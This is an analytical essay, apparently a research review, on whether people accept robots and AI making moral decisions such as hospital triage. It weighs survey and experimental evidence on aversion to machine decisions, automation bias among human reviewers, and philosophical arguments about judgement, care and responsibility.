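Uniqueness neglect could explain why, in some experiments, people resisted a program less when it assessed an average person instead of themselves. A lack of mind can't explain that difference, because the program lacks a mind in both cases. But Jason was a stranger to everyone in the surgery studies, and they still preferred the doctor. Some may have wanted a doctor to consider what was particular about Jason, but nothing in the story suggested he was unusual.

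A related worry is that a machine will treat everyone alike. For *'That's just weird'*, Milford, Elger and Shaw (2025) interviewed 46 experts on self-driving cars between March 2022 and July 2023 about cars that might have to choose whom to kill. One expert disliked the idea of every car doing the same thing and saw the variation in human drivers' decisions as an advantage. Another welcomed uniformity, because programmers would have to spell out society's principles and could remove the inconsistencies of human reasoning.

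The first expert's argument is weaker than it looks. If two drivers make opposite choices in identical situations, that doesn't mean they are paying closer attention to the people in the road. In a hospital, such variation would make a patient's chance of getting the last bed depend on who is on duty. Patients presumably want a decision-maker who notices relevant differences between them, and a program could in principle detect more of these than a hurried doctor.

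Noticing personal circumstances probably also matters more in some jobs than others. A care robot that reminds a resident about therapy should know that her sister is visiting that afternoon. In triage, an exception for one patient means a longer wait for someone else, so people may want a robot to pay less attention to such circumstances.

### Counting lives coldly

Utilitarians judge an act by its overall consequences, so they may accept harming one person to save several. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, examined whether people expect machines to judge this way and whom they trust. In four studies with 2,604 UK participants, they asked about AI that gives moral advice and leaves the decision to a human, so the results are only indirect evidence about letting machines decide.

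In the first two studies, either a human or an AI gave advice on dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby so that enemy soldiers don't find the people hiding with it. The human and the AI justified the same advice in the same words. Participants trusted the AI less, were less willing to trust it on other issues, and would have blamed someone more for following its advice.

Participants also expected the AI to be more utilitarian. In the second study, they were more surprised when the AI gave non-utilitarian advice than when a human did. In the last study, 377 people read how four advisers responded to a dilemma in which an armed man will blow up a building unless an employee kills a colleague. The dilemma had three versions, including one in which the killing would save about 1,000 people instead of five. One adviser always recommended the killing, one never did, and the other two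 changed their advice between versions. When asked which adviser was most likely to be an AI, 48.5% chose the one who always recommended the killing, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

Which adviser seems most machine-like depends heavily on the options people are given. An earlier version of this study, with 189 participants, didn't include an adviser who always recommended the sacrifice. Participants then thought the most machine-like adviser was the one whose advice changed for an irrelevant reason, such as whether the killer would use his hand or a pillow. So people may also picture a machine as erratic.

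The expectation that machines will apply cold arithmetic does not fully explain why people object to them, because people also trusted an AI less than a human when both advised against killing. In the second study's dilemmas about killing, this gap in trust was larger when both advised against it than when both advised in favour, after Myers and Everett accounted for how far participants agreed with the advice. People seem to give a machine less credit than a human for advising against killing.

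An experiment by Chinese researchers with 195 undergraduates suggests the same thing. As The Debrief's *An Ethical Dilemma* reports, participants judged an AI less moral than a human whether it diverted a runaway trolley to kill one person instead of five or did nothing. In a second experiment, where the agent could save the five by pushing someone off a footbridge, participants judged humans and AI alike, based only on whether the agent pushed. Neither result suggests that people judge machines less moral mainly for choosing the greater good.

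The explanation could still be right, because one good answer may not change what people expect next time. In the first two studies, participants who agreed with a human's advice tended to expect to agree with that person again. They were less inclined to expect this of an AI, as if its good advice had been a fluke. So even if a hospital robot once refused to sacrifice a patient, people might still worry that it will sacrifice one tomorrow.

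People do not always object to impartial decisions, either. Some of the dilemmas in the second study were about helping, such as whether a woman should spend a week building houses for strangers or keep her lonely mother company after an operation. About two-thirds of participants favoured helping the person close by. They also placed less trust in advisers who recommended the greater good, but this difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for whether participants agreed with the advice. Myers and Everett cite other research in which political leaders gained trust by endorsing impartial help. Triage staff have a similar public role, and few patients would want a nurse to put her own mother first. People might therefore mind a machine's impartiality less in an emergency department than in a family's home.

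### Someone to answer for the decision

Accountability came up repeatedly in the interviews about self-driving cars, but the experts did not agree on who would be accountable. Sixteen of the 46 said that a car's fatal decisions come from elsewhere, such as its designers or its training data. One compared a car that kills someone to a lion, which people don't usually regard as ethical or unethical. Others feared that nobody could trace a decision back to a programmer, an ethics committee or anyone else.

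Programmers can be to blame for a machine's decision that nobody can trace, though Milford and colleagues see a contradiction in saying both. A manufacturer can be responsible for a car even if none of its engineers can explain why the car swerved left. For a bereaved family, having nobody to pay or apologise is a separate loss from being unable to learn about the death.

Several experts would have accepted a car's decisions if they could see how it reached them, and some would then have preferred the car to a human. Another expert wanted a human to approve either the action itself or the rule behind it. Approving the rule matters in emergencies, because a school could decide beforehand that a robot may grab a child in the road, and take responsibility for that decision.

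One expert guessed that some families might find a death easier to accept if a machine caused it, because "there isn't a face to blame". This is the opposite of what the accountability explanation would suggest.

These interviews show what worries some experts, but they don't establish why the public objects. The experts came mostly from Europe and the United States, and they were discussing crashes rather than care. The Finnish care home residents and the teachers in the focus groups raised similar concerns, but they often found someone to hold responsible. They may object less to a lack of accountability than to holding the wrong person accountable, or someone who couldn't have prevented the harm.

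When a machine only advises, the decision rests with a human who is accountable, but who also differs from the machine in other ways. In Bigman and Gray's Study 7, 100 people chose who should decide about Jason's operation. Only 4 chose HealthComp, 32 chose Dr Jones alone, and 64 chose Dr Jones with advice from HealthComp. This result fits every explanation, because Dr Jones can think and feel, can look at Jason, doesn't have to follow the arithmetic, and will have to face Jason's parents. It is harder to explain by accountability why nearly a third wanted no machine advice, since the doctor would have been just as accountable with it.

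Researchers could test the effect of accountability alone with a story in which a machine decides and a named doctor accepts full responsibility in advance but can't change the decision. If people mainly want someone to answer for the result, they should be more willing to let this machine decide than one nobody takes responsibility for. They might instead say that the arrangement is unfair to the doctor.

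### After the arrival of chatbots

If people object mainly because machines seem bad at thinking and communicating, the objection should have weakened since 2018. HealthComp's low agency rating was based partly on whether people thought it could communicate with others, and anyone who has used a chatbot would probably answer that differently now. British participants in the waiting-list study objected less to a program than participants in Bigman and Gray's first six studies objected to machines. But a queue for physiotherapy is much less frightening than Jason's operation, so the comparison can't show that attitudes have changed. Repeating the surgery study with its original wording would be a simple test.

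The studies by Myers and Everett show that people still distrust moral advice from AI after the arrival of chatbots, at least in Britain. The distrust is partial, since participants tended to rate the AI's trustworthiness above the midpoint of the scale. Myers and Everett deliberately avoided the look of existing chatbots, so people who regularly ask a chatbot for advice might have reacted differently to a familiar interface.

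People may also follow moral advice from a machine that they say they trust less than a human. Myers and Everett describe a 2023 experiment in which Krügel and colleagues showed participants ChatGPT's advice on the footbridge dilemma, labelled as coming from either ChatGPT or a human. The advice influenced whether participants thought it acceptable to sacrifice one person to save others, and its influence was the same under both labels. This is a reason to be careful with the reassuring results for advisory roles, because a doctor who would never let a robot decide might still give its recommendation as much weight as a colleague's.

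### Fear of mistakes or objection in principle?

Bigman and Gray came closest to separating these two in Study 9, in which 201 people chose whether Dr Jones or HealthComp should decide about Jason's operation. Only 7% chose HealthComp when both had a 75% success rate, but 72% did when HealthComp's rate was 95% and the doctor's was 75%. Most people who prefer a human at equal performance therefore seem willing to switch for a large enough improvement.

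The other 28% chose the doctor even though his decisions turned out badly five times as often. Some may not have believed the figures, or may have thought that a success rate for other patients was a poor guide to Jason's case. The rest are the most likely to have objected in principle. They are a minority, but a hospital with a thousand patients would have a few hundred of them.

In a second version of Study 9, each participant rated only one decider, after reading that doctors on average succeed 75% of the time. Permissibility averaged 2.94 for Dr Jones and 2.49 for HealthComp, and a success rate of 95% made no reliable difference. Bigman and Gray infer that expertise makes machines more acceptable only when people can compare it directly with a human's. But the higher rate didn't help Dr Jones either, so people may just find a single success rate hard to use.

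The machine's disadvantage in this version was also much smaller than the paper suggests. The paper reports a partial eta squared of 0.34, but the test statistic printed beside it implies 0.034, or about 3% of the variance rather than a third.

Even people who only fear mistakes can be hard to satisfy, because they often expect fewer mistakes from a machine than from a human. Bonnefon and colleagues describe a representative German survey about predicting who will default on a loan or commit another crime. Respondents thought human experts would be wrong 20 to 30% of the time, which is probably too optimistic, but required machines to be wrong less than 10% of the time. A hospital robot that made slightly fewer mistakes than nurses might therefore meet the same resistance as one that people reject in principle.

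Some people's objections to machine decisions seem to depend on how much they trust the humans who would otherwise decide. According to Bonnefon and colleagues, a growing number of studies suggest that groups who fear biased human decisions are the least averse to machine decisions. Pew's 2026 figures on insurance claims don't clearly fit this pattern, since Black Americans were no more open to AI than white Americans, but people may expect an insurer's software to share the insurer's biases.

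Some objections to machines making moral decisions aren't matters of principle, but better performance can't answer all of them. The worry that a machine will overlook unusual patients is a fear of a particular kind of mistake, and the remedy is better information and judgement. Someone who dislikes cold arithmetic wants a different rule, so a machine that applied the old rule more accurately would only make matters worse. Someone who wants accountability needs a hospital or manufacturer that will explain the decision and accept the consequences.

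The objection that machines lack feeling is harder to classify. Someone who only wants the decision-maker to understand a patient's feelings might accept a machine that has no feelings itself. Another person might believe, whatever the machine's success rate, that nobody should decide about a death without being able to grasp what dying means to the patient. These two people would look the same in Bigman and Gray's ratings, because both would give a machine low scores for experience and permissibility.

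The objection may not be specific to moral decisions. Bigman and Gray did not compare moral decisions with non-moral ones, and they acknowledge that people may be averse to machines making either kind. Many Americans want human review even of appointment scheduling, which would fit this explanation.

Nobody in these studies had anything to lose from the decision. Bigman and Gray suggest that the aversion could be weaker or stronger if the life of a participant's own child were at stake. A mother who would choose HealthComp for Jason might refuse it for her son because she thinks no program could understand him. But she might also care much more about the 20 extra successes in every hundred decisions.

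## Does the boundary hold once robots and AI are in use?

Most people in the surveys and experiments were judging machines they had only read about. A few researchers have studied people who dealt with a robot in person, and millions of patients now ask chatbots about their health. Their behavior sometimes seems to contradict the survey findings, but several of the contradictions are smaller when we consider what the machine was allowed to decide.

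### A robot dog in a Boston emergency department

*Assessment of the Acceptability and Feasibility of Using Mobile Robotic Systems* (Chai, Dadabhoy and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial with real emergency patients. Between April and August 2020, a four-legged robot called Dr Spot carried a tablet computer to patients at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston for their triage interviews. The researchers invited 51 patients and 41 agreed, but technical problems with the robot prevented one from taking part. Of the other 40, 37 (92.5%) were satisfied with the robot, and 33 (82.5%) found the interview as satisfactory as one in person. Even if everyone who declined is counted as dissatisfied, almost three-quarters of those invited were satisfied.

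The robot did no triage. A clinician steered it through the department with a handheld controller and interviewed the patient over a video link. The robot didn't choose its own route, so it had even less authority than one that fetches a patient on a doctor's orders. The patients had accepted a video interview with a clinician through a legged robot, which isn't strong support for robot triage.

The patients also had an unusual reason to like the robot, because in the first months of the pandemic a clinician at the bedside could infect them or catch the virus from them. All of them were medically stable, so nobody had to rely on the robot in a crisis. The trial is good evidence that a strange-looking machine doesn't put most patients off, at least when they can talk to a human through it. To test whether patients would accept the robot's decisions, the researchers would have had to let it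 tell some of them to wait.

In August 2020, Chai and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 Americans about six hospital tasks, without showing or describing a robot. About three-quarters thought a robot would be useful for measuring vital signs without contact or for turning a patient in bed, and two-thirds for helping with a remote interview. Only 42% said so about drawing blood and 39% about placing a drip. None of these tasks lets the robot decide which patient gets care, so that can't be people's only worry, and they probably also fear that the needle will go in the wrong place.

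### Health decisions without a doctor

In a January 2026 survey of 1,007 US adults commissioned by the Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026), 42% were open to AI as part of their care, down from 52% in 2024. The share who thought AI could make some health processes more efficient fell from 64% to 55%. Yet the hospital also reports that 51% of adults had used AI to make an important health decision without consulting a medical professional. Americans seem to be becoming less open to medical AI while relying on it for decisions that doctors say it shouldn't make.

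The 51% probably refers to people who use AI, and almost certainly not to all adults. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reports that 32% of adults had used chatbots for health information in the past year. SSRS ran both surveys, and began KFF's only five weeks after finishing Ohio State's. Half of all adults can hardly have made important health decisions with AI if only a third had recently asked it about health. If the 51% refers to those who use AI for health, and KFF's figure is right, about one adult in six has made such a decision.

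The decisions people make with AI may also be less serious than they sound. In the Ohio State survey, 62% said they used AI to understand symptoms before deciding whether to seek medical care, but only 25% used it to compare treatments or help choose one. These percentages are also too high to describe all adults. People nearly always decide on their own whether to see a doctor, and before chatbots they used a search engine or asked a relative. PBS describes an assistant principal who works up to 70 hours a week and uses ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot to decide whether an ailment is worth taking time off for.

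This is still a form of urgency triage, but only the patient can overrule the machine. If the chatbot wrongly suggests that chest pain can wait and the patient stays home, no nurse will notice the mistake. Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media* reports that about 42% of people who had used AI for advice on their physical health never followed up with a professional. Some of them presumably had only minor problems, so the figure doesn't show how many needed a doctor.

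### Choosing for oneself and being decided about

The Ohio State figures don't show that many people reject AI in their care and then let it settle an important health question, which would be inconsistent. If one adult in six has made such a decision with AI, all of them could be among the 42% who are open to it. Even if the 51% figure applied to all adults, as few as 9% could have decided with AI without being open to it.

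People who ask chatbots about their health but object to hospitals using AI to make decisions about them could defend that position. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash chooses when to ask, can rephrase the question or also ask a friend, and can ignore the answer. A patient ranked in a queue by a hospital's software may not know the software exists and can't ignore its ranking. Most of Pew Research Center's respondents wanted to be told about AI in their care, which people already know when they open a chatbot themselves.

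Surveys usually ask people to imagine AI replacing a doctor they would otherwise see, but some chatbot users would otherwise get no advice. One in five people who use AI for health told KFF that the cost of care or trouble getting it was a major reason. These users may prefer a doctor just as strongly as everyone else. Others use both. More than half of recent users in West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) used it to look up health questions before or after seeing a doctor.

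So a distinction between making a decision yourself and having one made about you fits the evidence better than hypocrisy does, though no survey has tested it directly. Some cases involve both, as when a mother decides, after asking a chatbot, whether her son's fever can wait until morning. The distinction also doesn't explain all chatbot use, because people may use one simply for convenience when they are tired and the surgery is closed.

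People can also use a machine but withhold information from it. Cambridge Judge Business School describes a 2026 experiment, published in *Nature Health*, in which participants reported symptoms in a fictional triage case. Those who believed they were dealing with an AI gave poorer reports than those who believed they were dealing with a doctor. Yeun Joon Kim, one of the researchers, attributes this to distrust. The effect was moderate, but it could make a triage robot perform worse in use than in testing. Tests on complete case notes would not reveal the problem, because those notes include the information that patients may leave out.

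### Who gets the blame when a doctor was involved?

In surveys, support for AI in medicine depends heavily on a human making the final decision. Kim and colleagues tested how much this helps after medical care has injured a patient, in two experiments published in *npj Digital Public Health* in 2026. Participants held the hospital more responsible, and were more likely to say they would take legal action, if AI had been involved than if only a human doctor had.

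The second experiment varied how the doctor and the AI worked together. In one arrangement, the AI did the main task under limited oversight. In another, the AI produced a result, which the doctor then reviewed or built on. In the third, the doctor made an independent assessment and worked the AI's input into it. According to Cambridge Judge Business School, this last arrangement made people hold the hospital significantly less responsible and made them less likely to say they would complain.

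The second arrangement closely resembles the human review that many of Pew's respondents would accept. People may therefore approve of a final check when they imagine it in advance, but find it a poor excuse once a patient has been harmed. A relative could reasonably ask why the doctor didn't catch the machine's error. But blaming someone for harm is different from judging whether a practice should be allowed, so these participants might still have said that hospitals may use AI with a final check.

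The researchers suggest that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaborative clinical process. This is sound advice if the doctor assesses the patient independently. But if the doctor only clicks "approve", the same presentation would lead people to judge the hospital more leniently than it deserves, and a patient couldn't tell from the hospital's leaflet which was happening.

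### Robots as moral advisers

Most of Bigman and Gray's participants preferred that a machine only advise on Jason's operation. An advisory role is supposed to keep the moral decision with a human. How well it does so depends partly on how the advice affects the person who receives it.

Starr, Malle and Williams (2021), in *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*, used the runaway mine train scenario again. This time a human repairman has to decide whether to sacrifice one miner to save four, and he quickly asks his assistant, either a human or a robot, for an opinion. The assistant recommends either switching the train or leaving it alone. The researchers recruited 555 people, and after exclusions each of the four versions had 71 to 77 participants. The table gives average blame, from 0 to 10, and trust in the assistant's ability and reliability, from 0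 to 7.

| Adviser and advice | Blame | Trust in ability and reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Human, switch the train | 3.30 | 4.66 |
| Human, leave it alone | 3.39 | 4.19 |
| Robot, switch the train | 4.16 | 5.15 |
| Robot, leave it alone | 5.26 | 3.86 |

The robot got more blame than the human overall, although the evidence was conclusive only for advice to leave the train alone. Participants found the robot about as capable as the human on average, and more capable when it recommended the switch. But they rated it lower on moral trust (3.66 against 4.55), which covered whether it seemed ethical and sincere.

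Two details weaken the results. Nearly 39% of those who read about the robot said it wasn't a proper target of blame. The researchers excluded them, so the robot's blame scores come only from people willing to blame it. The paper also reports moderate evidence that people trust humans more overall, with a Bayes factor of 2.6. This means the data are 2.6 times as likely if there is a difference as if there is none, which is below the researchers' own threshold of 3. The evidence for a gap in moral trust is much stronger.

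These participants were judging advice to somebody else. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 US military cadets on a strategy course who received the advice themselves, from an adviser they had worked with for three months. In a simulated command centre, 41 cadets worked with a humanoid robot and 21 with a human who gave the same kinds of help, such as gathering intelligence and checking targets.

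At the end, each cadet faced an imaginary war with five options. These ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians, with about six million deaths in total, to sacrificing all the civilians to save all the soldiers, with about four million. The options in between spread the deaths across both groups. The cadets chose once without advice, again after their adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, and a third time after the same adviser recommended the one with the fewest civilian deaths.

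The first advice changed the choices of 20 of the 41 cadets advised by a robot (49%) and 10 of the 21 advised by a human (48%). The second changed the choices of 34 cadets, all towards saving civilians, including 28 of the 30 who had changed their choices the first time. Sixteen of those 30 returned to their original choices. About a third of all the cadets ended up more protective of civilians than they had been at the start.

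The cadets' written comments about the robot were much less favorable than the numbers. One explained, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Another called the robot useful for intelligence but not particularly trustworthy for advice. Several treated its recommendation as one input among others, and hardly anyone claimed to be simply following it. Those who changed their minds mostly gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die. One cadet called the human adviser an idiot, but nobody questioned whether he was capable of moral reasoning.

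Doubting the robot's moral authority therefore didn't stop cadets as a group from shifting toward its advice. This isn't necessarily irrational, because a recommendation can remind someone of a consideration that is valid whoever mentions it. A cadet who had overlooked the total number of deaths, for example, could learn something from a machine with no morals. But a person who feels they reached their own conclusion may not notice how much the order of the advice influenced it.

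Tossell and colleagues conclude that robots can influence moral judgments as effectively as humans, but a study of 62 cadets can't establish that. With groups this small, the true shares of cadets who changed their minds could differ between groups by about 25 percentage points in either direction. No group answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers because being asked again suggested that the first answer was wrong. The advice was also given as text, and one cadet in the human group couldn't remember who the adviser was, so three months of working together may have mattered less than the text itself.

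### How reviewers come to defer

Kim points to research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated systems, in which people often rely on capable machines that they don't necessarily regard as intelligent. The public's doubts about machine minds may therefore do little to stop reviewers from deferring to a machine once it has a good record.

Ravi Tripathi, the chief health informatics officer at Ohio State, says that AI is inaccurate 2% of the time. The real rate must vary a great deal between tasks, but if a robot that ranks emergency patients has that error rate and a nurse reviews 50 rankings per shift, she will find one mistake on average. If a proper check takes three minutes, she will spend two and a half hours of each shift checking, and in more than a third of her shifts there will be no mistakes to find. After a few weeks, she will probably start to skim, especially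 when the waiting room is full.

Agreeing is also easier than disagreeing. The robot's ranking is already on the screen when she starts, so she looks for reasons to change it instead of forming her own view. If she overrides it, she may have to write down why. If the patient then gets worse, the record will show that she ignored a machine that is usually right, whereas if she had accepted a bad ranking, she would at least have followed the system.

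As the software improves, the nurse gets even less practice at recognising its mistakes. If it got one ranking in 500 wrong, she would encounter a mistake once every ten shifts on average. Patients may still benefit. If the nurse alone would get one ranking in ten wrong, they are safer when she defers to a robot that gets one in fifty wrong than when she always follows her own judgement. Her review is then nearly useless as a human decision, even though the results have improved.

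This is a problem for a boundary that rests on human review. A hospital could officially require staff to make the final check for years while they approved almost everything the machine recommended. The machine would in effect be deciding alone, but because nobody had proposed that, nobody would have asked patients about it.

The nurse's shift is only an illustration. The cadets were answering a hypothetical question rather than reviewing a queue of patients, and they are not clinicians. Their answers show that a machine's advice can influence people who distrust it, but they don't show how often a tired nurse would miss a robot's mistake. A hospital could find out by planting a few wrong rankings in a simulation and counting how many its staff catch.

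It could also ask the nurse to record her own ranking before she sees the robot's. That would bring her role closer to the independent assessment that reduced blame in the second hospital experiment, and it would make any disagreement obvious. But it would also use up much of the time the robot was supposed to save, and managers in an emergency department with too few nurses would be tempted to drop the nurse's ranking.

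### AI triage in Britain's National Health Service

Some parts of the National Health Service (NHS) already use AI to support triage. RAND Europe's *Using AI to support triage and navigation in the NHS* describes how patients increasingly seek care by first filling in an online form for their general practice or using NHS 111 online, a medical advice service. There is still little evidence on how NHS services use AI in this process, or on what works and for whom.

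DECIDE, a research centre run by the University of Oxford and RAND Europe, is evaluating AI triage at patients' first point of contact with the NHS, mostly in general practice. The researchers are studying which products are in use, how well they work, whether they treat patients fairly, and how triage could be built into the NHS App. They are also asking what patients, staff, suppliers and policymakers would consider good AI triage. The team includes two representatives of patients and the public.

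These systems are software, and they mostly rank or route people who have time to wait, as in the British waiting-list experiments. They could therefore show whether people in a real queue object as mildly as the participants in those experiments did. Signs of objection would include complaints and the number of patients who abandon the form and telephone instead. The evaluation could also record how often staff change the AI's suggestion and how long they look at it first. If staff almost never change a suggestion, the software could be excellent or nobody could be checking it, so the researchers would need to compare the AI's answers in a sample of cases with the judgement of clinicians who hadn't seen them.

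Telling patients that AI will read their form may make triage less accurate. If British patients are like Pew's American respondents, they will want to be told. But if they are also like the participants in the symptom experiment, some will then describe their symptoms less well, and the AI may rank their cases as less urgent than they are. The experiment was about chatbots, and a form with fixed questions might prevent much of this problem. A practice could also tell patients that a doctor will read their answers too, if that is true.

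## Should robots be kept to the boundaries people draw?

A hospital could find out exactly how its patients feel about AI triage and still not know whether to use it. Patients who object may have a good reason, or they may underestimate how often nurses make mistakes, and a system that nine in ten patients approve of can still be unfair to those it ranks too low. The hospital also needs a moral argument about what it ought to do. Several arguments for reserving some decisions to humans are older than almost all of the surveys.

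### Decisions that need judgement

In the 1960s, MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by building its replies from what the user had typed. He was shocked that many users took the program seriously and confided in it, according to his obituary in The Tech (*Joseph Weizenbaum*, 2008). In 1976 he published *Computer Power and Human Reason*. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, said it was about the immorality of giving computers tasks that only humans ought to do.

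Weizenbaum accepted that artificial intelligence might be possible but argued, according to Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, that computers should never make important decisions because they will always lack qualities such as compassion and wisdom. He distinguished deciding, a calculation that someone can in principle program, from choosing, which takes judgement and can include non-mathematical factors such as emotions. In a passage quoted in *The Limits of Computation*, he also wrote that computers had reinforced an existing pressure on people to see themselves as mechanisms. If a hospital lets software rank its patients, staff might gradually stop noticing anything about the patients that the software can't measure.

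But triage nurses already do a lot of deciding in Weizenbaum's sense. In the Manchester Triage System, which many European hospitals use, a nurse picks one of about fifty flowcharts to match the patient's complaint and works through a list of signs, starting with the most dangerous. The first sign that applies determines which of five categories the patient goes in. Rules for scarcity can be even stricter. Under New York State's 2015 guidelines for a ventilator shortage, a triage officer or committee not involved in treating the patients makes the decision, and must choose at random between patients with equal claims. The guidelines are designed to keep a doctor's compassion for her own patient out of the decision.

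Weizenbaum could answer that people chose the factors in those guidelines, and that a nurse can notice when a patient looks much sicker than the flowchart suggests. His distinction is a good reason for humans to write the rules and make the exceptions, but a weaker reason for a human to produce every ranking.

### Care without concern

*In the hands of machines* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006), by a philosopher and an aged-care consultant, objects to robots that look after older people. Sparrow and Sparrow argue that caring about someone who is suffering partly means recognising that we share their frailty, as when a friend's pain moves us to tears. A robot has no such frailty, so an older person who feels loved by one is mistaken. Most of us want to have friends, not just to believe that we have them. In their view, anyone who gives an older person a robot hoping they will make this mistake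 is therefore deceiving them, even if it makes them happy.

The Sparrows also doubted that an obedient robot does much to support a care home resident's autonomy. When a resident tells a cleaner where to put her chair, the cleaner moves it and also respects her by taking her wishes seriously. A robot would move the chair without giving her that respect.

The Sparrows' other worry was that managers would use robots to replace staff, whatever the designers intended. They expected this because staff accounted for 75 to 80% of operating costs in Australian homes for people with high care needs. For many residents, the people who wash them or clean their rooms are their only regular company. The Sparrows accepted that robots could help to lift patients or carry trays, as long as residents didn't lose any staff time.

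The argument about deception is weaker than it was in 2006. Pupils in Chicago learned from robots which openly said they had no feelings, and many people rate a sympathetic reply highly even when they know a chatbot wrote it. The Sparrows accepted that someone might enjoy a robot without being deceived, but they compared this to enjoying an interesting view from a window. They also thought no robot of the time could hold a normal adult's interest for more than a few hours, which would be hard to claim now that robots can use language models.

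The argument about deception hardly applies to a triage robot, which doesn't need to pretend to love anyone. The argument about staffing does apply, because a hospital that buys a robot to help its tired nurses could decide a year later that it needs fewer nurses.

### Acting for the right reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Purves, Jenkins and Strawser wrote about weapons that choose their own targets. According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), they thought the existing objections to them depended too much on the machines' current shortcomings, which engineers might one day fix.

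Purves and colleagues made two objections of their own. The first is that nobody can reduce moral judgement to a set of rules, so a machine that follows rules will make moral mistakes. The second is that even a machine that always picked the same targets as a good soldier wouldn't be acting for the right reasons, because it can't act for reasons at all. They compare it to a soldier who kills only legitimate targets but does so out of racism, or to a sociopath who is unmoved by moral considerations. Most people wouldn't want an army to recruit such soldiers deliberately, even if they made no mistakes.

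The hospital equivalent might be a nurse who ranks patients accurately because she enjoys having power over them. Patients would be right to find her disturbing, but many would still choose her over a kind nurse who made five times as many mistakes. Purves and colleagues consider their reason against letting machines make life-or-death decisions a strong one, but say that other reasons could outweigh it, for instance if machines made significantly fewer mistakes than humans. So even if they are right, a hospital could use a triage machine that made far fewer mistakes than its staff.

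The right reasons could also be those of the people who install the system. Managers who do so because they want fewer patients to die are acting for a good reason, even if the software isn't. This still leaves nobody with a reason for putting this particular woman behind this particular man, but that may be almost as true when a nurse follows a flowchart at the end of a twelve-hour shift.

The objection about rules has a different problem, which is that many machines no longer follow rules that people wrote. Matthias pointed out in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that neural networks can learn distinctions their trainers can't express as rules. This may bring a machine closer to human judgement, but Matthias thought it also made holding anyone responsible harder.

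### Who answers for a machine that learns?

According to Matthias, a person is responsible for an action only if they had enough control over it, meaning they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently. With an ordinary machine, the operator is responsible as long as it works as the manual says, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. A machine that keeps learning in use can behave in ways that neither could have predicted, so Matthias concluded that blaming either would be unjust.

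One of his examples is a program that looks for cancer cells in lung biopsies where no experienced pathologist is available. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but as a result it gives more false alarms. A healthy patient who gets a false alarm may suffer great distress and expense, but the designers did the best they could. Requiring an expert to check every result would defeat the program's purpose, because it was meant for places without one. An emergency department that buys a robot because it is short of nurses would face the same problem.

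Some people deny that there is a responsibility gap. AI Futures' *AI and Moral Responsibility* uses the history of lifts to make this case. When automatic lifts replaced human operators, liability moved to the manufacturer for faulty design, the building's owner for poor maintenance or the passenger for misuse. But those lifts followed fixed instructions, whereas Matthias had already considered a lift that learns traffic patterns and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour.

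A better reply is that people still control whether to use the machine. A hospital that knows its system ranks one patient in fifty too low can't predict which patients will be affected, but it can accept responsibility for them in advance, much as employers answer for their staff's mistakes. Matthias comes close to this reply in his notes. He allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a lift that learns without proper warnings, and observes that societies use taxes and insurance to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

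One reason people give for objecting to machines making these decisions is accountability. Money and an apology from the hospital might not satisfy a family who want to blame whoever made the choice. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* makes the more radical proposal that engineers build military robots that can interpret human blame and respond to it. A triage robot built this way might improve after a complaint, but few families would feel that it had been held accountable for a death.

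### A system that makes fewer errors than tired staff

Suppose 1,000 patients come to an emergency department at night over several weeks. Tired staff would rank 100 of them too low, and a triage system would rank only 20 of them too low.

The case for using the system is strong. With the staff in charge, 80 more patients wait too long, and they could reasonably object to waiting because everyone else prefers a human. Having people set the rules and letting nurses make exceptions would partly meet Weizenbaum's concern. Purves and colleagues accept that a large enough improvement can outweigh their objection. The hospital can close much of Matthias's gap by taking responsibility, and it can answer the Sparrows by keeping its nurses and giving them more time with patients.

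However, the 20 patients the system harms may not be among the 100 the staff would harm. Some could be patients whom even a tired nurse would have ranked correctly, and their families could truthfully say that the system had harmed them. This objection isn't decisive, because any new treatment that helps more people than the old one may also harm a few whom the old one would have helped.

It matters more which patients the 20 errors affect. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 patients don't speak the local language, and 15 of the system's 20 errors affect them. Their error rate is 15%, compared with 10% under the staff if the staff's errors are evenly spread. For everyone else, the rate falls from 10% to about 0.6%. The system is far more accurate overall but makes things worse for people who already find it hard to complain. The hospital could let nurses rank those 100 patients, which would also reduce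 total errors from 20 to 15.

The argument from accuracy also depends on there being a correct ranking. In urgency triage, doctors can often tell afterwards who should have gone first, but medical facts alone don't determine who should get the last ventilator. So accuracy, the best argument for machines, is weakest for scarcity triage, where some visitors in Karlsruhe thought a robot should have no authority.

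### How much should public attitudes count?

Suppose the hospital can show all this and most of its patients still object. One view is that their objection is evidence about values, since many people may have noticed something the theories leave out. In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) think that moral intuitions can help to justify a policy unless they come from prejudice or bias, and that agreement across cultures often strengthens them. On this view, people's reasons matter more than their numbers. A patient who objects because he expects the robot to make more mistakes than a nurse is making a factual claim that the hospital can check. Someone who would choose a doctor even if the doctor had a much lower success rate than the robot may be giving evidence about values.

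Another view is that public support helps make a policy legitimate, whether or not the public has any special insight. Patients have to live with the rules, so they should have a part in making them. When a government is choosing between policies, Savulescu and colleagues consider public support a reason in favour of one, though other reasons can outweigh it. They point out that the majority doesn't get a veto, because in a democracy an unpopular law can be legitimate if the public took part in making it, for instance by electing the people who passed it.

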